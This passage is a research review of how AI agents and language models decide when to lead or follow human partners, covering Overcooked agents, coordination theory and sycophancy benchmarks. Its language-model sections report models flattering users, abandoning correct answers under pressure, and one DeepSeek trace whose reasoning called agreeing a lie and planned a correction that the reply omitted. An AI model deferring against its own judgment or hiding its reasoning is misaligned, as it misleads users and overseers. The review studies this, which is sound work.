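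These choices support the idea that no single role is right for a whole task, but switching didn't obviously help the players. Nargund and colleagues used a strong chess engine to measure how much each move worsened the position. Players' moves lost an average of 0.79 of a pawn after a switch and 0.60 when they kept the same role. Switching may have distracted players, or they may have switched when they were already confused. The positions before a switch were no more critical than others by the researchers' measure, but players could still have been confused, because a position can be difficult for one player and easy for another.

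To switch roles at the right time, an agent would need to anticipate what the person wants. Nargund and colleagues trained a model to predict switches from the chess position, the player's eye movements, the clock and earlier choices. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.39 and perfect prediction scores 1, the full model scored 0.56. The position alone gave 0.51, while eye movements and timing alone gave 0.42, barely better than guessing.

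Only half of the switches the model predicted were followed by a real one. An agent that changed roles based on these predictions would often go against the person's wishes, so Nargund and colleagues suggest that when the model predicts a switch, the agent offer a different division of work and let the person decide.

### Accepting an agent that steers

The best evidence here for a leading agent comes from *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which tested an agent trained to steer its team, both with one partner and in groups of three. Teams scored higher with it than with other trained agents, and people didn't rate it substantially worse for fluency, trust or satisfaction. On several of the ratings it did better. So people don't necessarily object to influence when it helps the team, even if they object to a partner that takes their targets.

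An agent can also improve results and ratings by following well. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot inferred the person's goal and adapted to it. The more trials people completed, the more they preferred this robot to ones that didn't predict their goals. Researchers who ask people to choose only once, after a three-minute round, would miss a change like this and could also miss growing irritation with a partner that seemed helpful at first.

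Low stakes make the results harder to apply to serious work. In the target game, participants lost no money when they lost a point, and in Overcooked they lost a small bonus. The people arranging blocks believed they would lose a dollar for each mistake, although the researchers never took the money. Someone with more to lose might insist on control, or might care less about contributing and more about getting the right result.

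Which leader is better can also depend on the goal. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite a study of warehouse order picking in which productivity was higher when the person led and accuracy was higher when the robot did. In some DHL warehouses, robots already direct workers to each pick-up location. Those workers follow a machine for much longer than anyone in these experiments, but their employer chose the arrangement, so their compliance is weak evidence of what they would prefer.

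## Why agents trained by playing become rigid or passive

An agent that learns by trial and error takes on whichever role, leading or following, earned it the most reward in training, and that depends on the partners it trained with. An agent that practises only with copies of itself tends to become rigid, keeping to its plan even when its partner won't follow. An agent that practises with partners who never change their plan tends to become passive and wait for its partner to decide.

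The table game, with plan A worth 10 and plan B worth 6, shows how self-play produces rigidity. Two copies of a robot start by turning more or less at random, and each comes to favour the plan that has scored higher so far. If they start by choosing A less than three-eighths of the time, B scores higher on average and they settle on B. Otherwise they settle on A. They soon match every time, so neither copy meets a partner that turns the other way, and the robot never learns how to handle a disagreement. With a person who prefers the other plan, it may just keep pushing.

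Suppose instead that the robot trains with fixed partners, half of whom always choose A and half B. It can see which way its partner starts to turn, so it does best to wait and then match, which earns 10 with the A partners and 6 with the B partners. Pushing for A against a B partner always earns 0, so the robot learns not to do it. If it later meets a person who starts towards B but would have switched to A, it matches B and the pair gets 6. If the person also waits to see what the robot does, the table doesn't move.

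Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, find this second fault in the usual way of preparing agents for unfamiliar partners. Developers first create a varied population of partners, *P*, and then train an agent to get the highest average return with them:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi, \pi')\,]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is a partner drawn at random from *P*, and *J* is what the two earn together. Each partner in *P* sticks to one convention, so the agent learns to defer to any convention, however poor. Sriraman and colleagues tested such agents in a simulated factory, where a pair could build a product in five ways worth different amounts. With partners who could adapt to some of the five ways, most of the agents earned almost nothing, because both sides kept making non-committal moves while waiting for the other to choose.

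Training with a varied population can also produce an agent that doesn't adapt. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the agent may settle on one general-purpose policy that works reasonably well with everyone.

### The headstrong cooks

Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether it would also work for cooperation. A program usually benefits when its opponent in a competitive game departs from the best play, but when its partner in a common-payoff game does so unexpectedly, both players do worse. In their example, an agent picks the branch of a game that would earn 8 if its partner chose well, but the partner chooses badly and they earn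 1.

To test this, they built a simplified version of Overcooked that many later researchers have used, in which each soup delivered earns 20 points. They designed five kitchens, some with narrow passages where the cooks get in each other's way and others where the cooks have to divide the work.

To model how people play, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do next in a given situation. They made one model from half of the recordings to train an agent, and another from the other half to test that agent.

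Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the test model. The same was true of agents from population-based training, in which several agents practise together and copies of the best replace the worst. An agent trained with the human model did far better with the test model. Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all five was significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training).

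In one kitchen, a narrow ring, the self-play agents usually expected both cooks to go round in the same direction for any given part of the task, while people had no such preference. Carroll and colleagues call these agents "very headstrong" because they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model could both lead and follow. When fetching soup with a plate, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

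A rigid convention can also look like passivity. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. If the person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot. The researchers describe these informal observations as speculative, and they didn't count how often each behaviour occurred.

The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents. Some noticed that an agent always took the same route with its soup, and kept out of its way. The agent trained with the human model couldn't take advantage of people's ability to learn. The model was built from real human data, but it never learned during training, so the agent had no practice leading a partner who adapts.

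### Conventions or unfamiliar situations

Another possible explanation for these failures is that a self-play agent trains only on the situations that it and its copy create. If a person leaves a plate in an odd place, the agent may do badly because it has never practised that situation, even if no convention is involved. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely to be the main cause, partly because their planning program could handle any situation and still did poorly when it assumed an ideal partner.

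Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *OvercookedV2* by also training agents on situations that an unknown partner might create. This removed much of the difficulty, and they concluded that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations. They consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners and built a new version in which practicing a wide range of situations isn't enough to coordinate well.

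Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent in many different kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports an experiment that did this with automatically generated kitchens. Varying the kitchens helped agents work with new partners more than varying the partners did. Varying both may be better still. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), an agent trained with varied partners and kitchens outscored all the alternatives when paired with people in two of the original kitchens.

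So some of the apparent stubbornness of self-play agents is probably incompetence in situations they haven't seen. More practice can fix that, but an agent can't learn from it which of several equally good plans its partner has in mind, or whether the partner would change plans if the agent insisted.

### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

An agent could keep learning after training and adapt to each new partner as they play. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no way of doing this works with every partner who is also adapting.

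In their setting, Alice and Bob play the same game infinitely many times. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. She wants to do as well in the long run as if she had played the best fixed action from the start. Her shortfall is her regret:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{e}\, V(e, \phi) - V(\pi, \phi)$$

Here π is Alice's learning strategy, φ is Bob's strategy, *e* is a fixed action, and *V* is her long-run average payoff.

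Some Bobs are impossible to learn to cooperate with for a trivial reason. Suppose one Bob cooperates only as long as Alice has always played action 1, and another only as long as she has always played action 2. If she departs from that action even once, Bob permanently switches to an action that lowers her payoff from 2 to 1. Alice doesn't know which Bob she is facing, and whichever action she plays first, one of them will stop cooperating. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such partners by requiring Bob to be forgiving. If Alice starts playing one action forever, her long-run average payoff must be the same as if she had played it from the beginning, whatever happened before.

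Even so, for any learning method there is a forgiving Bob who defeats it. In the game they use for the proof, each player has *N* actions, with *N* at least 3, and both get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. Alice's regret is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^{2}$$

where δ can be as small as one likes. With 10 actions this is about 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

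The proof depends on whether Alice ever stops exploring. If she eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so. From then on, he reliably matches the action she was least likely to settle on and responds to all others at random. With 10 actions, there is at most a 10% chance that she settled on that one. If she settled on any other, she matches him only a tenth of the time, though his chosen action would have matched every time.

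If Alice never stops exploring, Bob plays at random each time she tries something new, and starts to match her only after slightly longer than she is likely to persist. Any action would have worked if she had stuck with it, but she nearly always gives up too early. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments to cover learners that might either stop exploring or continue forever.

This Bob is a strange partner, built to defeat Alice's particular method even though he gains nothing by it. Against some learners that may or may not settle, no computer program could carry out his strategy, so it remains open whether a programmable learner could cope with all programmable partners. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every partner, but agents may still be able to learn to cooperate with people. A designer has to assume something about how partners adapt, as Nikolaidis and colleagues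 do in the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model.

Assuming that Bob will react to a change in Alice's behavior within some fixed time excludes some ordinary learners. For example, if Bob responds to whatever Alice has done most often, then after 1,000 rounds of one action he needs about 1,000 rounds of another before he follows her. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts for a reason. In a cognitive hierarchy, for instance, level-0 players follow fixed strategies, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to the levels below it.

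The later paper *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) assumes that partners learn sensibly and already cooperate well with one another. A newcomer may still fail to cooperate with them, because the group may rely on an arbitrary signal that the newcomer doesn't know, like a secret handshake. With recordings of the group, however, an agent can imitate its members until it has reached a good pattern of play and learned what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best response leaves the partner nearly as well off as before. Because the agent copies only the opening, it needs far fewer recordings than if it had to imitate the group throughout. This is a theoretical argument for following first and leading later, and it covers games in which the partners' interests differ.

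### Training an agent with partners who wait

*NestRL* uses the cognitive hierarchy to train agents. Its version of Overcooked has three recipes. Each needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and neither cook can cross, so the two must choose the same recipe. They can't talk and have 40 time steps to deliver the dish. They play five such episodes in a row and can learn about each other over time.

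The level-0 agents are simple hand-written cooks that each make only one recipe. The researchers train level-1 agents with them. These agents can't change which recipe a level-0 cook makes, so they learn to wait. They committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes, typically 5 steps later. The researchers then stop training the level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent with them. If this agent also waits, nothing gets cooked, so it learns to commit to a recipe first.

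With new level-1 partners, the level-2 agent committed first in 79.6% of episodes. When it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe 84% of the time. Comparison agents trained only with fixed partners committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes, and the researchers attribute many of these agents' failures to the resulting deadlocks.

The researchers also trained the comparison agents with the waiting partners. These agents differ in how they remember and represent a partner, but all of them improved:

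| Agent design | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with partners who wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |

The training partners therefore seem to matter more than the agent's design. After nested training, LIAMX did best, ahead of NestRL's own design. LIAMX is LIAM with a memory that lasts from one episode to the next.

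Success didn't depend significantly on which partner committed first, but this comparison includes only episodes in which at least one ingredient of a recipe reached the plate. It therefore leaves out the deadlocks that leading is meant to prevent, so it doesn't show that leading is unimportant.

The researchers also trained agents jointly, in pairs that learned at the same time. These agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but in only 18.75% with agents from other training runs. The success rate of agents from nested training fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners. Some jointly trained agents from different runs failed together even when they had settled on the same recipe. The researchers attribute this to private signals that the agents had developed with their original partners. Unfamiliar situations could produce the same failures, and this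 is the explanation Gessler and colleagues favour.

In a user study, 25 people played two five-episode rounds with each of two agents, NestRL and PACE. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). By coincidence, NestRL also led its simulated partners in 79.6% of episodes. Deliveries rose during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 out of 7, against 2.56 for PACE). They rated it more proactive too, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

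People can thus see an agent that usually takes the lead as more adaptive than one that usually doesn't. But all three recipes were worth the same, so nobody gave up a better plan by following. The study supports having someone go first, and it provides little evidence about whether people would follow an agent if they preferred a different plan.

### When the partner may be unable to follow

In a harder version of the task, partners had different abilities, and each could make only two of the six recipes. The NestRL agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for agents trained with fixed partners. An agent built on the language model GPT-6.1, with no training for the task, succeeded in 33%.

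The agent had learned to probe its partner by picking up an ingredient, holding it and watching how the partner responded. The partner picked up an ingredient of its own after a median of 12 steps if it could use the one the agent held, and after a median of 29 steps if it could not. The agent's first choice suited the partner in 87% of episodes, probably in part because the agent remembered earlier episodes with the same partner.

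The agent recovered badly from the other 13%. After an incompatible probe, it switched to something the partner could make in 61% of episodes, and succeeded in only 21% of those. It never succeeded when it didn't switch. Overall, it succeeded in about 13% of the episodes that started with a wrong guess, and such episodes account for roughly half of its failures. Lack of time may be one reason, since waiting 29 steps for an answer uses more than a third of the 80 steps allowed in this version.

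Sriraman and colleagues also train their final agent with partners of limited ability, but they mix in partners who never adapt, so the agent has to find out whether its partner can be led. In a matching game of 20 trials, when a partner was fixed on the worst convention, the agent held out for 3 to 6 trials before switching to it, while most other agents switched after 1 to 3. When some conventions were better than others, the agent lost up to 5% with fixed partners by holding out, but gained 10% to 50% with adaptable ones. All these partners were simulated. The table-carrying robot faced the same trade-off in deciding how often to push for plan A, but its designers had to give it a formula for how people adapt.

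NestRL's final agent coordinated well with fixed partners in a second game, even though training only with adaptable partners might have made it rigid. In this game, two players have to collect the same item at the same moment. The agent succeeded 94% of the time with fixed partners. With new adaptable partners, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of the other agents.

### What the NestRL theorem assumes

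The NestRL paper also proves that nested training can't produce a "signalling convention", a way of coordinating that relies on an arbitrary code and fails when paired with any other solution to the game. Carroll and colleagues give an example from the card game Hanabi, where trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

The proof requires that:

- the level-0 agents are hand-written and use no such code;
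- each later agent learns the policy with the highest average reward across at least two partners, and some single policy would be a full solution with every one of them;
- the partners stay frozen while the agent learns.

If some policy does as well as possible with every partner, then any policy with the highest average must do so too, because it can't make up for a loss with one partner by gaining more with another. An agent with such a policy is therefore compatible with all its partners. An agent with a private code would be compatible only with partners who shared it, and no level-0 partner does. So no level-1 agent has a code, and the same argument applies to each level above.

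The second requirement is the hardest to meet. In the table game, if the robot and its partner move at the same time, no policy can match both an A partner and a B partner on the first move. Sriraman and colleagues note that an agent may earn less if it has to work out who its partner is than if it were made for that partner. The requirement is more plausible if success only means delivering a dish before time runs out, because the agent has a few steps to spare. Even so, the proof assumes that training finds the best policy, and in practice it may not.

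The theorem also doesn't explain why the NestRL agent leads. Its first step covers ordinary training with hand-written, fixed partners, the same training that produced agents that wait. The theorem rules out one cause of rigidity but doesn't address passivity. It doesn't guarantee success with people either, since they may do things that none of the training partners did. The evidence that nested training helps with these two problems comes from the experiments.

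### Good scores with little cooperation

Most of these studies measure cooperation by the team's score. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be misleading, because a team can score well even when the person does most of the work or the two players work separately.

They measure interdependence instead. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before a player can take it and the facts it makes true. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action makes true something the other player's later action needs:

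$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k})$$

Here add(*a*) is what action *a* makes true, pre(*a*) is what it requires, *i* and *j* are the two players, and *k* is the number of steps between the actions. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that is one interdependence. It is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks haven't simply handed it back and forth.

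Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, including 5 for a pilot, to play Overcooked with four kinds of agent trained with varied populations of partners. In one kitchen, neither cook could make soup alone. In the other, either cook could make soup alone, but passing onions over the central counter was more efficient than carrying them around it.

Teams with more constructive interdependence scored higher when cooperation was required (r = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but interdependence and score were only weakly related when cooperation was optional (r = 0.19). In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, two of the agents, COLE and HSP, each scored 120 points with a copy of themselves, but COLE averaged about 10 constructive interdependencies and HSP about 2.

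In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to cooperate, compared with 37% to 41% when cooperation was required. This looks like rigidity that does not show up in the score. However, an "attempt" is any action that the other player could build on, even putting down an onion just to free one's hands. This problem affects the NestRL results less, since both cooks had to contribute to every dish.

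In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward of three of the agents, equal to 0.3 times the number of constructive interdependencies achieved. The agents cooperated more, and their task scores stayed about the same. But rewarding every useful handover might also encourage needless ones, and the rule against handing an object back prevents only the simplest kind.

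## Whether language models lead and follow at the right times

Agents that learn by playing take on whatever role suits their training partners. Language models also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and raters may reward a model for going along with them. This can lead to sycophancy, which is agreeing with what a user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Sycophancy weakens one of the better arguments for an agent that follows, which is that it can report what it knows and let the person decide. If the table-carrying robot says that plan A gives it a better view of the door, then takes this back when the person objects, the person has to decide without that information.

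Language models can also be too unwilling to follow. In early experiments with coordination games, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option. A model can both give way to a confident user in conversation and ignore a partner's pattern of play in a game.

### How training on approval can produce deference

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind they prefer. Training then shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised case, the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

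$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the model before this stage of training, *r* is the reward model's score, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the base model agrees 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Agreeing answers then score about 0.41 points more than corrections in the usual statistical model of such comparisons. If β is the strength of training, the trained model agrees 27% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 5. If the base model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise this to 7%. A slight bias among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often, but mainly on questions where the base model's answers were already mixed.

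Raters may favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. To measure how common this bias is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggests something false, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. For those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the output more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers to choose from. For the other questions, the same procedure made the output less sycophantic, so approval training doesn't always teach deference.

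The best-known failure in practice is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

### When a user keeps objecting

Some of the strongest recent models usually don't give in to a single mistaken objection. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models as engineering tutors by showing them a student's correct solution and a question in which the student insists it is wrong. Open-weight models gave in on 34.6% of the tasks they could solve themselves, with rates from 20% for MiniMax-M3 to 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. But Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5% of the correct solutions, more than the 95% of problems it had solved on its own, and Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5%.

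It is harder for a language model to hold its position in a longer argument. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument on every turn. Each conversation opened with a question that assumed something false or relied on a stereotype, and ended after 25 turns or when the model under test asserted the user's belief as a general truth. The table shows how often each model had given in by the 5th and 25th turns.

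| Model | False premise, turn 5 | False premise, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false premises include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never stated the correct position. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them specifically not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to defend a fact against someone who keeps disputing it.

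In most of the cases where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position when the model gave in, which looks much more like deference than persuasion. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

The percentages probably overstate how often real users would get a model to give in, since few people would raise 24 objections in a row. They also depend on how the simulated user argues. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in by turn 5 in 50% of conversations when the arguments were tailored, but in only 20% when they followed a fixed script. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% to 26% for other kinds of argument. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including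 its own, though a human annotator agreed with it on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

### Seeking approval or misjudging evidence

A model that agrees with a mistaken user may be seeking approval, or it may be giving too much weight to whatever it has just read. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the second explanation covers much of what people call sycophancy. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with a claim that supported a wrong answer, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed an expert or a reference work far more often than they followed the user. They also followed the user about as often whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

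The private grader is a good test of whether the model is trying to please someone at that moment. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training, because a habit learned from approval could persist when nobody is there to approve. An unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

A model that ignores mistaken users may also ignore good evidence. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5's resistance preserved right answers when the suggestion was wrong, as half were, but Opus 5 also resisted in cases where it should have changed its mind.

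Training against sycophancy can make this worse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes training four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted that it was wrong. On one set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama-3.1-8B give in 33 percentage points less often, but also made it 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. Training for both goals at once reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. The conflict isn't inevitable, though. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same anti-pressure training made Llama-3.1-8B better at both resisting pressure and using evidence.

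Other tests also suggest that a model can be good at resisting false assertions without being good at accepting corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions of spatial and physical reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions least often, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well and accepted substantially more corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that even an uninformative challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if its reply can be long enough for it to reason before answering. But objections often do more harm than good. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) put six models under false pressure, and all six changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers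 to right ones.

### GPT-4 and the partner who took turns

Evidence of rigidity comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games with one another and with simple programs. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination. One of the coordination games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players prefer different options but score only if they choose the same one. When they matched, the player who preferred that option got 10 points and the other got 7.

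People who play this game repeatedly often settle on taking turns. The researchers therefore wrote a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Each would have earned 85 points by taking turns, but GPT-4 earned 50 and its partner 35. GPT-4 still repeated one option when the researchers changed the names of the options, the cover story and the payoffs, though it switched to whichever option the new payoffs favoured.

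GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternation but didn't use this to choose its own moves. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it got the alternation right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was an outside observer of the same game. When they had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5, and the share of matching rounds rose from 50% to 80%.

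Akata, Schulz and colleagues published the work in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, adding more models and an experiment with people. In the published results, when GPT-4 was the first player, it gave way in 60% of rounds to a program that always chose the other option. It accommodated this program more than a partner that offered to take turns. As the second player, it never gave way to such a program.

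In the experiment, 195 people played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. One condition used plain GPT-4, and the other used GPT-4 instructed to predict the participant's move before choosing its own. Participants believed that their partner might be a person. In the Battle of the Sexes, they scored higher with the predicting version (regression coefficient 0.74, 95% interval 0.32 to 1.15) and matched its choice more often (coefficient 0.33, p < 0.001). Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't differ noticeably between the two versions. They were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

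A later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had similar trouble. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, found that it coordinated unstably in the same game when it chose directly from the history of play. They added a procedure that keeps several guesses about the partner's strategy and uses each one to predict the next move. A guess's value *V* then moves towards +1 if the prediction was right and towards −1 if it was wrong:

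$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V), \qquad r \in \{-1, +1\}$$

The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, a large part of a ten-round game. After each round, the agent also reviews what it could have earned and revises its strategy. With both additions, it earned more than plain GPT-4o against most partners, including the one that alternated. But Liu and colleagues ran each game only five times, and all the partners were programs or other language models.

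### Groups of models that change too much

Models can also fail to coordinate because they adjust too readily. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares groups of models with groups of people in a game where each player picks a number and the group tries to make the sum equal a hidden target. Players have 15 rounds and can't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

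Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 less than the target. They would hit it if each added 10, or if one added 30 and the others kept their numbers the same. If all three added 30, they would overshoot by 60. So the players need to split, without talking, into leaders who keep to their numbers and followers who adjust around them.

The human data come from an earlier study of 18 groups with 2 to 17 members, and Maini and colleagues ran model groups of the same sizes. When people knew the size of the error, they corrected about 77% of it per round on average, while the models corrected about 139%. An error of 30 shrank to 7 for people but became an error of about 12 in the opposite direction for models. People also changed their numbers less as they approached the target. Some people kept the same number for a whole game, which no model did. The share of people who did this rose from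 4% in small groups to 19% in large ones, which left the other players with fewer changing numbers to adjust to.

Knowing the size of the error helped people much more than it helped the models. Groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average with this information, compared with 5.0 to 11.3 for the models. When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", small groups of models were faster than people, needing 6.7 to 9.0 rounds compared with 9.3. People also improved from one game to the next, while most models didn't. Mixing different models in a group made their behaviour more varied but didn't improve the results.

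To see whether training could reduce the switching, the researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number if it gave a coherent reason. The share of rounds in which it kept its number rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Groups often did best with versions from the middle of training, which kept their numbers some of the time. This makes sense, since a group can't correct an error if no member changes its number. Developers can therefore change how often a model switches, but this training didn't teach the model when to switch, because it rewarded keeping the same number rather than reaching the target.

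### Choosing who moves in a shared maze

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested more directly whether models involve a person at the right times. A model and a person each control one avatar in a maze, and the team finishes as soon as either avatar reaches the exit. The aim is to use as few turns as possible, and only one avatar can move per turn. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own avatar. On each turn the model has three choices:

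- move its own avatar;
- guide the human, by recommending a direction and giving them the turn, although they may go another way;
- hand over the turn without a recommendation.

The researchers controlled who had the advantage by choosing where the avatars started. One avatar always started five moves from the exit, and the other started five or seven moves away. The prompt didn't include these distances, so the model had to work them out from a list of open passages.

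Each model first solved 50 mazes alone, with ten turns per maze. Four people then played 480 games, 120 each, with 40 games for every combination of model and starting advantage. The last three columns show how often the model's first decision was to involve the human.

| Model | Mazes finished alone | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Human's route shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
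| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models nearly always acted for themselves unless the human was closer. Their mistakes also wasted little time. If the model wrongly moves its own avatar first and the person then takes the five-move route, the team finishes in six turns instead of five. When the human's route was shorter, teams with Qwen 3.8 averaged 5.18 turns, almost exactly what one would expect if the model wasted the first turn in 17.5% of games and no other turns. Across all turns in these games, it moved its own avatar just 3% of the time.

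Command R involved the human often, but not when it made the most sense. Over whole games, it guided the person on 60% to 65% of turns whichever avatar was closer to the exit, and fewer than half of the directions it chose led towards the exit. Its teams finished 45% of the mazes when the human started closer and 18% when the model did. Command R might look like the best collaborator if models were judged only by how often they involved their partners.

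Every model that handed over its first turn also gave a recommendation. This is weak evidence of reluctance to give up control, because a model that can see the whole maze has little reason to withhold advice from a partner who can't. The person never knew anything useful that the model didn't, so even when the model gave the person the turn, it was still leading by choosing the route for the person to carry out. The study shows that strong models can tell when a partner is better placed to act, but it doesn't test whether they would adopt a partner's plan because it is better than their own.

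The evidence is also narrow. The four human players were all study authors, and every maze was a five-by-five grid with only one path between any two cells. The link between ability and good timing rests on comparing three stronger models with one weak model, which dates from 2024 and ran without step-by-step reasoning. Because there were so few players and mazes, the 82.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol has a 95% interval from 60% to 100%. The prompt called the partner a "teammate" and never identified it as human, so the models may behave differently with a partner they know is a person.

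### Which faults remain

Excessive deference persists in models released in 2026, especially when a user keeps pressing. The strongest models in the tutoring test resisted a single objection well, but Tang and colleagues tested other models in their long arguments, so the strongest models may still defer too much under repeated pressure.

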